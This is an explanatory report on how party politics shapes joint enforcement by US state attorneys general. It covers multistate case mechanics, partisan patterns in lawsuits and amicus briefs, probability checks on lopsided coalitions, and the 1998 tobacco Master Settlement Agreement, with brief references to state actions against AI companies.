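# Party politics among US state attorneys general and the stability of AI oversight

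## State attorneys general and how they bring joint cases

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who represents the state in court, advises its government, and sues companies that cheat or harm the public. Each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia has one. These officials now enforce most of the US law that applies to AI companies, partly because Congress has done little to regulate them. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general was still asking Congress to regulate the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). The news site PYMNTS reported in *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) that attorneys general apply existing consumer protection, privacy, and professional licensing laws to AI, so a company can be investigated without breaking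 any statute that mentions the technology.

All 51 attorneys general are Republicans or Democrats. Their party matters because they don't all enforce the same laws in the same way, though for a long time the big joint cases crossed party lines. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026), now tells its clients to expect separate Democratic and Republican coalitions, which still work together on a few subjects, including AI and children's online safety. The party of these officials can therefore affect which of them sue an AI company and whether their successors continue the case.

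### The office and its powers

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. In the other seven, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses by secret ballot in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. Elected attorneys general serve four-year terms, except in Vermont, where the term is two years. Tennessee's attorney general serves eight years. The seven unelected offices are just as partisan. MultiState's *Attorney General Trends & Analytics* treats party control of these offices as following the governor's party, although the governor does not choose the attorney general in Maine or Tennessee.

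Because most attorneys general are elected separately from the governor, a state can have a governor from one party and an attorney general from the other, and the governor usually cannot do much about it. MultiState, a government-relations firm, counts only Alaska and Wyoming as states where the governor can dismiss the attorney general at will. Stateside's *2026 Attorneys General* (2026) also lists Hawaii and New Jersey as states where the attorney general serves at the governor's discretion, so the number is between two and four. Attorneys general elsewhere have used their independence to oppose governors. In 2016 Roy Cooper, the Democratic attorney general of North Carolina, refused to defend House Bill 2, a law on bathroom access that the state's Republican governor had signed, and the governor had to hire outside lawyers at public expense. In Maine, Governor Paul LePage, a Republican,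 sued the Democratic attorney general, Janet Mills, for declining to pursue cases that he wanted.

Attorneys general have the same independence in enforcement. They decide which companies to investigate and sue, and can shape policy that way without a vote in the legislature. In many states the office also keeps powers inherited from English common law, so it can go to court for the public interest even where no statute directs it to. Legislatures can still widen or narrow the office's authority, and they set its budget. Lately they have often been generous with funding. Illinois, for example, raised its attorney general's funding by 22.4 percent, to $85.7 million, for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Gibson Dunn.

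Ambition also affects which cases attorneys general choose, because those who hope to run for higher office have a reason to prefer cases that voters will notice. The law review article *Does Method Matter?* (2025) concludes that elected attorneys general are more likely than appointed ones to run for higher office afterwards, though it warns against generalising across states. In 2024, three sitting attorneys general won governorships: Josh Stein in North Carolina, Bob Ferguson in Washington and Patrick Morrisey in West Virginia.

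### Consumer protection law and public nuisance

Attorneys general can sue under many kinds of law, including antitrust and privacy statutes, but two legal claims run through most of what follows.

State attorneys general rely mainly on consumer protection law. *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a set of law-school course materials from Open Casebook, explains that every state and the District of Columbia has a statute against "unfair or deceptive" business practices and empowers its attorney general to enforce it. In a 1977 example, General Motors had put Chevrolet engines into Oldsmobiles without telling buyers, although it had built its Oldsmobile advertising around the brand's own Rocket 88 engine. In *Prepared Remarks of Robert M. Langer to the NAAG Eastern Region Meeting*, Langer (2023) recalled the owners as the angriest consumers he dealt with in his years at the Connecticut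 attorney general's office. The cars worked, but the company had misled buyers about them, and the same reasoning would apply to a developer that advertised a chatbot as safe for children while knowing it was not.

Public nuisance is a much older claim, against conduct that harms the public at large. If a factory's waste fouls the river that a town uses, the state can ask a judge to make the factory stop and pay for the clean-up, without having to show that the factory deceived a customer. Attorneys general have extended this claim to products. A 2023 suit against Meta, the owner of Instagram, alleged both a breach of consumer protection law and a public nuisance, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*. A New Mexico judge's 2026 order is an example of a remedy for harm from an app. The judge held Meta partly responsible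 for a crisis in young people's mental health, Good Morning America reported, and ordered it to pay $567 million and change the design of its apps. Meta plans to appeal.

### How a multistate action works

A multistate action is an investigation, lawsuit or settlement that several attorneys general run together against the same target. Participation is voluntary. In *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*, Singer, Stempson and Chun (2022) report that a panel of attorneys general and their staff repeatedly said that each state is a sovereign and can leave at any time. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), in a history first published in 2021, put the average at 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year.

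The modern practice began with the General Motors case. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so the states could not bring a single federal case under it. Each state sued in its own courts under its own statute, and then they negotiated together. Several states named a representative to a national negotiating team. According to Langer, most of these representatives were lawyers in their late twenties. After many months, 44 states settled for about $40 million. The attorneys general who signed included Bill Clinton, a Democrat from Arkansas, and David Souter, a Republican from New Hampshire.

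Most of these actions now begin with staff lawyers rather than the elected attorneys general. *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), written by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke for companies under investigation, describes staff lawyers in different states who talk on weekly calls and at conferences. They take up a matter together after a run of complaints, a whistleblower's report or a news story. In other cases, one state investigates alone, finds that the practice is national, and invites others to join. Career staff who have worked together for years have less reason than the attorneys general to care about one another's party.

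Usually one or more lead states and an executive committee of perhaps a handful of offices do the daily work of a joint case, deal with the company's lawyers and report to the other states. According to NAAG, an executive committee that included California and Colorado led the investigation of the consulting firm McKinsey over its opioid work. India Currents reported that California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont led the Meta investigation. Four of these states had Republican attorneys general and four had Democratic ones. Committee members have influence over the settlement terms, and sometimes over how the money is divided. Mondaq's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process* summarises a conference session at which panelists complained that committees sometimes divide a settlement in ways that are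 unfair to the other states.

A fictional teaching case by Peter Brann in Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy* shows how politics can enter this stage. New Hampshire's two-person consumer division discovers that a large Ohio retailer has been selling its customers' data. The division cannot read all the documents itself, so it calls other states. Ohio joins the committee, and its new chief deputy says on a call that he or she hopes the investigation will not become a "witch-hunt" against a prominent local company. Arizona also volunteers, possibly for the fees, although its conservative attorney general has shown little interest in consumer cases. The retailer then hires Arizona's previous attorney general, who calls his former subordinate. Because the case is invented, it is not evidence of how often such things happen, but a real company could make the same moves.

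The states then gather evidence, mainly through civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an attorney general can issue before filing a lawsuit. A demand can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. Private plaintiffs mostly have to sue before they can compel evidence. Troutman Pepper Locke warns that by the time a demand arrives, the states have often read the complaints, studied the advertising and made test purchases, and already know what their case will look like.

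The law sets a deadline for bringing most claims, and time keeps running while the company produces documents. The states therefore ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while the two sides talk. National Law Review's *FTC CIDs and Tolling Agreements* reports that FTC staff routinely ask for such agreements, which the agency presents as giving companies time to collect material and argue their side. The unspoken alternative is an early lawsuit. Tolling also matters for party politics because it lets an investigation run for years, and so across elections.

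Singer and colleagues also attribute slow negotiations to disputes over confidentiality, differences between state laws, the volume of documents, delay by defence lawyers, and disagreements among the states. Both sides have reasons to accept the delay, since companies may be able to reach one settlement instead of fighting dozens of cases, and small offices get lawyers they could not afford. Brian Frosh, then Maryland's attorney general, called these actions a "force multiplier" at a 2022 conference (Rabkin, Singer and Chun, 2022, *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates*). Jim Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, was less enthusiastic on the same panel. He thought joint cases could draw an office away from its own residents' complaints towards priorities set by others, and he had pulled Maine out of some of them.

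If the talks succeed, the settlement can range from an informal promise, to a signed undertaking to the attorney general called an assurance of voluntary compliance, to a consent judgment, the strongest form. A judge enters a consent judgment as a court order, so the court can punish a breach as contempt. Because the states sue under their own statutes, lawyers commonly file the same terms as a separate consent judgment in each participating state. If the states have already sued together in one federal court, a single judge can approve the settlement for all of them.

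If settlement talks fail, the case goes to trial, though the two sides can still settle after it begins, as they did in the Meta case. The investigation of Meta opened in November 2021. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), a coalition of states filed a joint federal lawsuit in October 2023 while others sued in their own courts, and the joint case reached trial in August 2026. The two sides settled about a week later, subject to the judge's approval. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta admits no wrongdoing, that only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the terms, and that individuals and school districts keep their own claims. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. Florida had been one of the eight lead states five years earlier, which shows that a place on the executive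 committee does little to commit a state to the final settlement.

### Party organisations and the party balance

Four organisations connect these offices. The Republican Attorneys General Association raises money for Republican candidates and coordinates legal strategy among Republican offices, and the Democratic Attorneys General Association does the same for Democrats. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) is a nonpartisan forum for all attorneys general. It offers training and administrative help but has no say over whom the states investigate, and by its own account is not a party to any lawsuit or settlement. After several members had withdrawn, NAAG agreed in December 2022 to alternate its presidency between the parties each year to protect its neutrality. The Attorney General Alliance, which grew out of a conference of western states, is a bipartisan forum where attorneys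 general also meet companies.

Before the November 2026 elections, Stateside counted 27 Republican and 24 Democratic attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's. Neither party could bring a 40-office case by itself, since Republicans would have needed at least 13 Democrats and Democrats at least 16 Republicans. Republicans held four of the seven offices that voters do not fill, and Democrats held three. Virginia's voters had moved one seat to the Democrats a year earlier, according to Crowell & Moring's *Key Takeaways to the State Attorneys General* (2025). In 2026, 31 offices were on the ballot, and Democrats won five that Republicans had held, though the Kansas result was still unconfirmed when WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026) appeared.

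### Durability, credibility and capture

Three tests help in judging what party does to these cases.

An enforcement action is durable if it or its terms outlast the officials who began it. A pending investigation may not last, because a new attorney general is free to drop it. A consent judgment is more durable because changing it requires a judge, but someone still has to notice a breach and go back to court. Meta's obligations run for ten years, which in most states means at least two more elections for attorney general, and the winners will decide how closely to monitor compliance.

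A state's threat to sue is credible to a company if the company expects the state to carry it out, and credible to courts and the public if they accept that the case rests on its merits. Brann's two-person office rarely tries a case, so it has little of the first kind of credibility on its own and gains a lot by joining with others. A partisan motive can strengthen the first kind and weaken the second, because an attorney general with a political stake in a fight may be more likely to see it through but less likely to persuade a judge that the law was the reason for starting it.

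Capture means that an enforcer serves the interests of a company, donor, law firm, party or revenue stream instead of the public. It need not involve a bribe. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* reports that Meta is holding back about $5.3 billion of the settlement until Google and TikTok adopt similar limits for young users, and that some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation". The states now have a financial reason to press Meta's competitors. If the limits protect teenagers, the public would also want the states to do this, so the payment terms alone don't show whether the criticism is fair.

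## How party affects who joins a joint case

Party matters a great deal when attorneys general sue the federal government and, on the evidence so far, much less when they sue companies. Since January 2025, groups of Democrats have brought most of the joint suits against the federal government, while attorneys general from both parties have continued to sign large settlements with companies. Attorneys general also join cases for reasons other than party, but some of these reasons correlate so closely with party that a list of signatories can be misleading.

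### Why an office joins or stays out

The most obvious reason to join a joint case is to share its cost, but towards the end the settlement money matters more. Once a company has agreed terms with most of the states, an attorney general who refuses to sign mainly gives up the state's share of the payment. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (Lemos and Young, 2018) takes this point from the political scientist Paul Nolette. A long list of names on a settlement is therefore weak evidence that both parties wanted the case.

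Harm to a state's own residents can bring together attorneys general's offices that differ politically. NAAG's *About Multistate Enforcement Actions and Settlements* reports that in 2021 Colorado and Wyoming jointly settled with the organisers of a scheme that mailed people overpriced magazine offers disguised as renewal notices. Hundreds of people, most of them over 60, had complained. Colorado's attorney general was a Democrat, and Wyoming's worked for a Republican governor. The same year, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Utah joined a federal case against Home Depot over lead paint. Utah's attorney general was a Republican and the other two were Democrats, but all three states run their own lead-safety programmes with federal authorisation, which explains the group better than party does.

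Wanting credit with voters gives attorneys general a stronger reason to join cases along party lines. Miller (2025), in *State Attorneys General*, argues that ambitious attorneys general often benefit from extremely partisan positions, and suing a president of the other party is an easy way to take one. When Greg Abbott, now the governor of Texas, was its Republican attorney general, he described his working day as "I sue the federal government and I go home". His successor, Ken Paxton, celebrated his 100th suit against the Biden administration in November 2024. A settlement over magazine mailers is unlikely to excite a party's supporters as much.

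### Suits against the federal government

Miller took totals for three presidencies from Nolette's database of these suits. Republican attorneys general filed 50 against the Obama administration, Democrats filed 139 against the first Trump administration, and Republicans filed 121 against the Biden administration. That is about six suits a year under Obama, who served eight years, 35 under Trump, and 30 under Biden. The Economist's *State attorneys-general are shaping national policy* (2024) reported from Nolette's work that Democrats sued the federal government more often in Trump's first term than in the previous 16 years.

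States have sued the second Trump administration even faster. Nolette's data include nearly 100 multistate suits between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Versus Trump*. In Trump's first term, the 100th came early in the fourth year. Other counts differ, probably because people disagree about which suits to include. The Democratic Attorneys General Association's *Democratic AGs File 100th Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration* (2026) dates the party's 100th suit to 1 April 2026. *Judicial Federalism*, by Farnsworth and Linford for the National Federalism Commission, an interstate body, counts only 57 multistate suits in the second term, although its figure of 160 for the first term is higher than Miller's. In all these counts, the party out of power in Washington brings most of the suits.

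A joint case can include nearly all of a party's attorneys general. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Jenner & Block, puts the number of Democratic suits at more than 60 by mid-November 2025, many with 20 or more signatories. There were 23 Democratic attorneys general at the time. Republicans sometimes joined together on the opposing side. In June 2025, 22 Democrats signed a brief against the deployment of National Guard troops to California, and 26 Republicans signed one in support.

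These groups form quickly because the parties prepare them in advance. Democratic attorneys general met in early 2024 to plan for a possible Trump victory, and they challenged his order on birthright citizenship the morning after his inauguration. According to Bloomberg Government, attorneys general choose targets at party conventions and divide the work in online meetings. Benjamin Flowers, a former Republican solicitor general of Ohio, said that lawyers in Republican offices often already know each other from law school, court clerkships and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. An office from the other party probably doesn't hear of the plan until the group has filed.

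Attorneys general seldom sue presidents of their own party, although in principle the states share an interest in limiting federal power whichever party leads them. Farnsworth and Linford found 13 suits by Democrats alone against the Obama administration and eight against the Biden administration. Lemos and Young call a dispute over whether Washington or the states should decide a question "vertical", and a dispute among states over what national policy should be "horizontal". They would like the parties to cooperate more in vertical disputes, as when Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi filed a brief supporting California's right to allow medical marijuana, though all three opposed the policy. If most suits against Washington were vertical, attorneys general would sue presidents of their own party fairly often.

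Attorneys general of the same party do not all sue equally often. Arizona's Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, had joined or filed 30 suits against the second Trump administration by November 2025, and Cronkite News (2025) found that all but one of the other 22 Democratic offices had filed more. Trump had carried Arizona a year earlier, so its voters may have held her back, though one state is weak evidence. Some governors have also joined suits themselves when their attorney general belonged to the other party. When a group led by Maryland sued over new limits on student loans in May 2026, the Democratic governors of Kentucky and Pennsylvania joined in their own right because both states had Republican attorneys general.

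### Signatures on Supreme Court briefs

The most careful measurement of party's effect uses amicus briefs at the US Supreme Court, which are written arguments from people outside a case about how the Court should rule. An attorney general needs nobody's permission to file one, and any number can sign the same brief. Signing takes little work and brings in no money, so it shows an attorney general's preferences more directly than joining a settlement does.

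In *Litigating State Interests* (2015), Lemos and Quinn studied 989 briefs that states filed in the 1980 to 2013 terms about how the Court should decide a case it had already agreed to hear. For each attorney general in each term, they compared the Republican share of cosigners with the Republican share of all attorneys general then in office. If party plays no part, the two shares should be close. They converted the gap into a z-score, which accounts for the number of cosigners. A score above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

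Until about 2000, the cosigners looked like a random sample of the attorneys general in office. Republicans then began to cluster, and in seven terms between 2003 and 2013 the average Republican's cosigners were more Republican than chance would explain. The average Democrat's cosigners were never significantly more Democratic than the attorneys general in office, and in the 2009 term they were significantly more Republican. Lemos and Quinn attribute much of the change to cases in which Republicans filed together and Democrats filed nothing. Many of these cases concerned criminal procedure, where Democrats may not want to argue publicly against the police. States took opposite sides in only about 6 percent of cases. In those cases, attorneys general from the same party tended to take the same side, especially from the mid-1990s.

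States where the attorney general's office changed party help show the effect of party, since the rest of the state stayed much the same. The party mix of these states' cosigners hardly changed. Democratic attorneys general in Kentucky, Louisiana, Montana, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Wyoming chose cosigners more as Republicans did than as other Democrats did. In *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 case on the right to own a gun, 31 attorneys general signed the brief for gun rights. Fifteen of them were Democrats, all from the West, the Midwest or the South. But the Democratic attorneys general of Arizona, North Carolina and Tennessee signed neither side's brief, so region doesn't fully explain who signed either.

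These results suggest that a state's voters and laws matter at least as much as the attorney general's own party. However, the results end in 2013, and attorneys general who differ in party from the rest of their state have become rarer. Before the November 2026 elections, Republicans held all six of the offices where Democrats had once signed like Republicans. Lemos and Young report that one party controlled the government in 31 states in 2017, and that the attorney general belonged to that party in at least 27 of them. They also use scores by the political scientist Adam Bonica, which estimate politicians' views from their donors. Among attorneys general elected from 2000 to 2012, even the most conservative Democrat scored to the left of the most liberal Republican. Donations are an indirect measure of views, and the scores do not show whether these officials stopped working together.

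### Suits against companies

Miller (2021) reports in *State Attorneys General, Political Lawsuits, And Their Collective Voice* that Nolette counted 686 multistate suits between 1980 and 2013. Most concerned antitrust, consumer protection, health care or the environment. Attorneys general split by party in suits meant to force a federal agency to act or to block a federal policy, but most of their suits against companies were bipartisan.

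The best-known figures on joint cases come from *Bipartisan Corporate Crime-Fighting by the States has Yielded Over $100 Billion* (2019), a report by Good Jobs First, which campaigns for corporate accountability. The group found 644 successful joint cases against companies since the beginning of 2000, with penalties of $105.9 billion. But it inferred bipartisanship from the size of the coalitions, reasoning that neither party could fill a large one alone.

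That reasoning works for the 172 cases in which 40 or more states took part, but those cases produced only $20 billion, about a fifth of the money. At least 260 cases included a majority of the states, which leaves up to 384 in which a single party could have supplied every participant. The parties were also less evenly matched at the start of the period. Lemos and Young count only twelve Republican attorneys general in 1999, so a majority of states could have signed a settlement that year without a single Republican. The report's stronger evidence is that Democratic and Republican offices frequently served together as lead states. However, the report is not an independent check on Nolette, because it relies largely on his database, according to Open Casebook's *Bipartisan Corporate Crime Fighting by the States*.

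Colin Provost, another political scientist, studied which attorneys general joined consumer protection cases, controlling for other influences such as how much harm the company had done in the state, residents' incomes and political views, and the presence of consumer groups. According to Lemos and Young's summary, an attorney general's own party had no significant effect on the chance of joining. The number of consumer groups in the state did have an effect, and so did residents' ideology, though only when the target was a Fortune 500 company. This is the best evidence that party did not drive these cases. It also suggests that voters' politics can still affect who joins when the target is a large company, as the backers of every leading AI developer are likely to be.

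The evidence on company cases in 2025 and 2026 consists of examples. Weaver and colleagues list joint letters to technology companies, including one in December 2025 in which 42 attorneys general demanded safety tests and warnings for chatbots. Such totals can include the five US territories, but even if all five signed, the party balance at the time means that at least nine Democrats and fourteen Republicans must have signed too. Signing a letter does not commit an attorney general to a lawsuit, however, and the antitrust suits on the same list had far fewer participants: 17 attorneys general in the case over Google's advertising business, 16 against Apple and five against the property site Zillow. Each of these groups is small enough to have come from one party, so their size is not evidence of cooperation between the parties or of its absence. The investigation of Meta, led by four Republican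 and four Democratic offices, is better evidence that the parties can still work together on a difficult case. Gibson Dunn, by contrast, advises expecting separate coalitions, and there are too few cases to tell which is more typical.

### Two coalitions against Google

One target can draw very different groups of attorneys general, as in the antitrust suits over Google's search engine. On 20 October 2020, two weeks before a presidential election, the US Department of Justice under President Trump sued Google for illegally protecting its monopoly in search. Eleven state attorneys general, all Republicans, joined the suit. In December a second group of 38 attorneys general, including those of Guam and Puerto Rico, filed its own suit over search. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, and Doug Peterson, Nebraska's Republican attorney general, led the second group.

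Many Democratic attorneys general joined the group that sued Google in December, so they clearly had no objection to suing. They had mostly stayed out of the federal suit in October, when a Republican administration was leading the case, the moment was politically awkward, and their own investigation was still under way. Either the politics or the timing could explain their absence, and the list of signatories is not enough to tell which. By early 2021 the Democratic attorneys general of California, Michigan and Wisconsin had joined the federal suit as well.

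Such federal involvement is common. According to Good Jobs First, a federal agency took part in 243 of the 644 company cases and often led the negotiations, so the administration can affect who joins even when the target is a company. The difference between the two Google groups did not last. One judge tried their cases together and ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. In March 2025 Ohio's Republican attorney general announced a final proposal, submitted jointly by the states and the Justice Department, to end the monopoly.

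### Could a lopsided group be luck?

One rough check on any coalition is how often a random draw would produce an equally lopsided party split. Coalitions of eight and fifteen members are useful examples because two coalitions of those sizes acted on OpenAI in 2026. The pool for the draw is the 27 Republicans and 24 Democrats in office before the November elections.

There are about 637 million ways to choose eight of the 51. Of these, 21.3 million contain seven Republicans and one Democrat, and 2.2 million contain eight Republicans. Together they make up about 3.7 percent of the total. Statisticians call this calculation the hypergeometric distribution, which applies to draws without replacement:

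P(7 or more Republicans) = [C(27,7) × C(24,1) + C(27,8)] ÷ C(51,8) ≈ 0.037

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A split of four and four, the most likely result, would come up about 29 percent of the time.

The 3.7 percent figure slightly overstates how surprising the group is. Someone who notices a group with seven Republicans would probably also have noticed one with seven Democrats, and counting both raises the chance to 5.3 percent. About one in twenty groups of eight would be this lopsided by luck. By the test that Lemos and Quinn applied to single cases, seven Republicans out of eight gives a z-score of about 2.1, just past their threshold.

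Chance does not plausibly explain a group of fifteen attorneys general who are all Republican. There are about 3.2 trillion ways to choose fifteen offices, and only 17 million of them are all Republican, so a random draw would produce such a group about five times in a million.

The odds also depend on how many attorneys general each party has in office. If five Republican seats passed to Democrats, a randomly drawn group of eight would include at least seven Republicans only 0.8 percent of the time. Lemos and Young criticise simple head counts for this reason, since a brief signed by twenty Democrats and five Republicans means something different when there are twenty Democrats in office than when there are 45.

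Ruling out chance does not establish a partisan motive, because attorneys general do not choose partners at random. Suppose that before the 2026 elections Mississippi's attorney general had invited the attorneys general of the four bordering states, plus Florida, Georgia and Texas, to join a case. All eight, including Mississippi's, were Republicans. A random draw of eight attorneys general would be all Republican about once in 290 tries, but choosing these states for geography alone would have produced the same result every time. Lemos and Quinn similarly warn that briefs with three Republicans on one side and three Democrats on the other might look like a party dispute when the disagreement is actually between upriver and downriver states.

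The lead state's contacts have the same effect. Staff lawyers call people they know, and if they met many of them through party organisations, the group will lean one way even when the case has no partisan purpose. An outsider can't distinguish these explanations using only a list of signatories, because it doesn't show which offices the lead state invited and which of them refused.

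## Tobacco: the 1998 settlement and the money that followed

In November 1998, 46 states settled with the country's largest cigarette makers, which have paid them every year since. The litigation began when one Democratic attorney general sued over the objections of his Republican governor. Officials from both parties eventually signed the settlement, including a Republican who had campaigned against the suits. Because the deal has run for more than 27 years, it also shows how a settlement fares after its negotiators leave office and how a steady income affects the officials who receive it.

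### From Mississippi to 46 states

Mike Moore, the Democratic attorney general of Mississippi, sued 13 cigarette makers in 1994. Smokers who sued for their own illnesses had usually lost, because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. Moore sued on behalf of the state, which had made no such choice but had paid for smokers' treatment through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Other attorneys general doubted the theory at first, and Mississippi legislators warned him not to waste public money on it, according to a profile in the magazine Governing. He relied on private lawyers, including Richard Scruggs, a friend from law school.

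Two months later, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *More States Plan to Sue For Costs Of Smoking*, attorneys general in six more states had lawyers studying similar suits. Lawton Chiles, the Democratic governor of Florida, and William Weld, the Republican governor of Massachusetts, signed laws that allowed their states to sue.

Kirk Fordice, Mississippi's Republican governor, went to court twice to stop Moore. He said the case was about "big bucks, big money and big publicity", according to the Deseret News' *Mississippi chief fighting suit against tobacco companies*. He also feared that it would give the state an anti-business reputation and lead to suits against makers of other legal products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi Governor Sues to Halt Lawsuit* (1996). Fordice argued that Moore needed the governor's approval to sue. The Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi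 High Court Allows Suit Against Tobacco Firms* reported that the state supreme court refused to block the case.

Mississippi, Minnesota, West Virginia and Florida sued in 1994 and early 1995, and all four had Democratic attorneys general. This is weak evidence of a party effect, because Democrats held most of the offices. With twelve Republicans among 51 attorneys general, as in 1999, four chosen at random would all be Democrats about a third of the time. Republicans began joining in 1996. The list of pending lawsuits in the California Attorney General's *Exhibits A-U* (1998), the annexes to the settlement, includes Arizona, California, Colorado, Illinois and Ohio, all of which had Republican attorneys general.

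The main quarrel over strategy was between two Democrats. By 1997 Moore was trying to negotiate a national settlement. This put him at odds with Hubert Humphrey III of Minnesota, whose office had collected 30 million pages of industry documents, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Anti-Tobacco Fight Is Now Tale of Two Attorneys General*. Moore's plan needed an act of Congress, and the Senate dropped the bill in June 1998. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had by then settled separately, and the other states negotiated a smaller deal that they could sign without Congress. The political scientist Martha Derthick objected to this route in *Up in Smoke* (2002), arguing that lawyers had used litigation to make national policy that should have been left to elected legislators.

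The result was the Master Settlement Agreement, which 52 attorneys general from 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed in 1998, according to NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. More than 45 tobacco companies eventually joined the four that signed at the start.

Bill Pryor, Alabama's Republican attorney general, signed the settlement. Pryor (1999), in *Novel Government Lawsuits Against Industries*, recalled warning two years earlier in the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times that the suits threatened the entire business community. *Challenge to the State Attorney General-Tobacco Cartel*, a case against the deal by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, explains that critics like him signed because the companies were going to raise prices in every state to cover the cost, so Alabama's smokers would pay whether or not Alabama took a share.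 Even a state that had never sued could join by filing a lawsuit within 30 days of the signing. Alabama had received $2.83 billion by 21 April 2026, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (2026).

### The Republican association

Writers often trace the Republican Attorneys General Association, founded in 1999, to the tobacco suits. Drilled, a climate news outlet, calls the association a response to Democratic-led tobacco litigation. Governing reported four years after the founding that the members wanted to stop "government lawsuit abuse" and return their offices to fighting crime. Multinational Monitor adds a financial motive, since trial lawyers were major donors to Democrats and tobacco companies were major donors to Republicans. It also suggests that the founders were reacting to Moore's leadership of NAAG at the time. The Texas Observer's *Capitol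 Notebook* suggests this in the same words, so the two articles count as one source.

By 1999 the states had settled, so the association's founders were mostly trying to prevent a repeat of the tobacco suits, which Fordice had also feared. Its first chairman, Charlie Condon, was attorney general of South Carolina when that state sued the cigarette makers in 1997. Pryor, another founder, spent his 1999 speech warning about suits against other industries. Some Republicans disliked the idea of a party association. Grant Woods, who had been Arizona's Republican attorney general when it sued the tobacco companies, told a NAAG convention that the attorneys general were a family and begged his colleagues not to go ahead.

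### What the companies agreed to

The contract, as given in the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement*, covers the companies' conduct as well as their payments. They may hand out free samples only in adults-only places, and they may not license their brand names for merchandise the agreement bars them from selling. They closed the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying body, and the Council for Tobacco Research. They agreed not to oppose eight kinds of state legislation on young people's smoking, such as limits on vending machines. They also promised not to support federal preemption, meaning any federal law that would override a state's rights under the agreement, so they could not escape its terms by asking Congress for such a law.

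The payments fall due every April "in perpetuity". Each of the original companies pays its market share of a fixed base amount, which rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018. Two main adjustments then change the total:

- **Inflation.** The amount grows each year by 3 percent or by the rise in consumer prices, whichever is greater, and the increases compound. NAAG's *Calculation of Inflation Adjustment Under MSA Exhibit C* (2026) puts the cumulative increase at 109.4 percent for the 2022 payment and 144.4 percent for the 2026 payment.
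- **Volume.** If the original companies ship fewer cigarettes than in 1997, the payment falls by 98 percent of the proportional drop.

The April 2022 payment is an example. The companies shipped about 475.7 billion cigarettes in 1997 and 171.0 billion in 2021, according to NAAG's *MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999-2021* (2022).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base amount | Fixed by the contract | $9.00 billion |
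| Inflation | × 2.0938 | $18.84 billion |
| Volume | × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − 171.0 ÷ 475.7)], or 0.3723 | $7.02 billion |
| Reduction for the four states that settled separately | × 0.889 | $6.24 billion |
| Colorado's fixed share | × 1.3709 percent | $85.5 million |

Colorado actually received $88.8 million that year. The difference comes from smaller items, such as payments by companies that joined the settlement later and an increase when the original companies' profits are high.

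The volume adjustment gives the states a financial stake in cigarette sales. Each pack that the original companies didn't sell in 2025 reduced the states' combined payment in April 2026 by about 81 cents. The yearly inflation increase in the payments used to offset much of this loss, but it no longer does. *2026 Tobacco MSA Forecast* (Dohrman 2026), by an economist on the Colorado legislature's staff, reports that sales fell by 10 to 12 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, far faster than the 3 percent minimum increase. The states had received $5.07 billion for 2026 by 21 April, less than in any year since 1999. When they signed, they expected about $206 billion by 2025, but they received $171 billion.

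### Companies outside the deal

A cigarette maker that had not signed the settlement owed the states nothing and could charge less. The settlement therefore encouraged every state to pass an escrow law, which makes a company outside the deal deposit money for each cigarette it sells there. According to a briefing for the Kentucky Legislature, the purpose was to stop those companies from gaining a significant advantage. NAAG's *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023) implies that their market share rose from 3.8 percent in 1999 to 8.4 percent in 2003.

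The contract enforces this by reducing payments to the states. If the participating companies' combined market share has fallen more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, their payments drop by three percent for each further point, up to a threshold of 16⅔ points. The cut applies only if a firm of economists finds that the settlement was a significant factor in the loss. A state escapes the cut if it had an escrow law in force all year and "diligently enforced" it. The states that did not meet this condition absorb its portion, so they can lose much more than their own share, and in principle a whole year's payment.

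The penalty can come a decade after the lapse, as it did in Pennsylvania. In 2013 arbitrators found that six states, including Pennsylvania, had not diligently enforced their escrow laws in 2003. Pennsylvania's regular payment fell from $337 million in 2013 to $204 million in 2014, though it received another $30 million under a separate agreement. Republicans had held the attorney general's office throughout 2003, and a Democrat, Kathleen Kane, held it when the payment fell.

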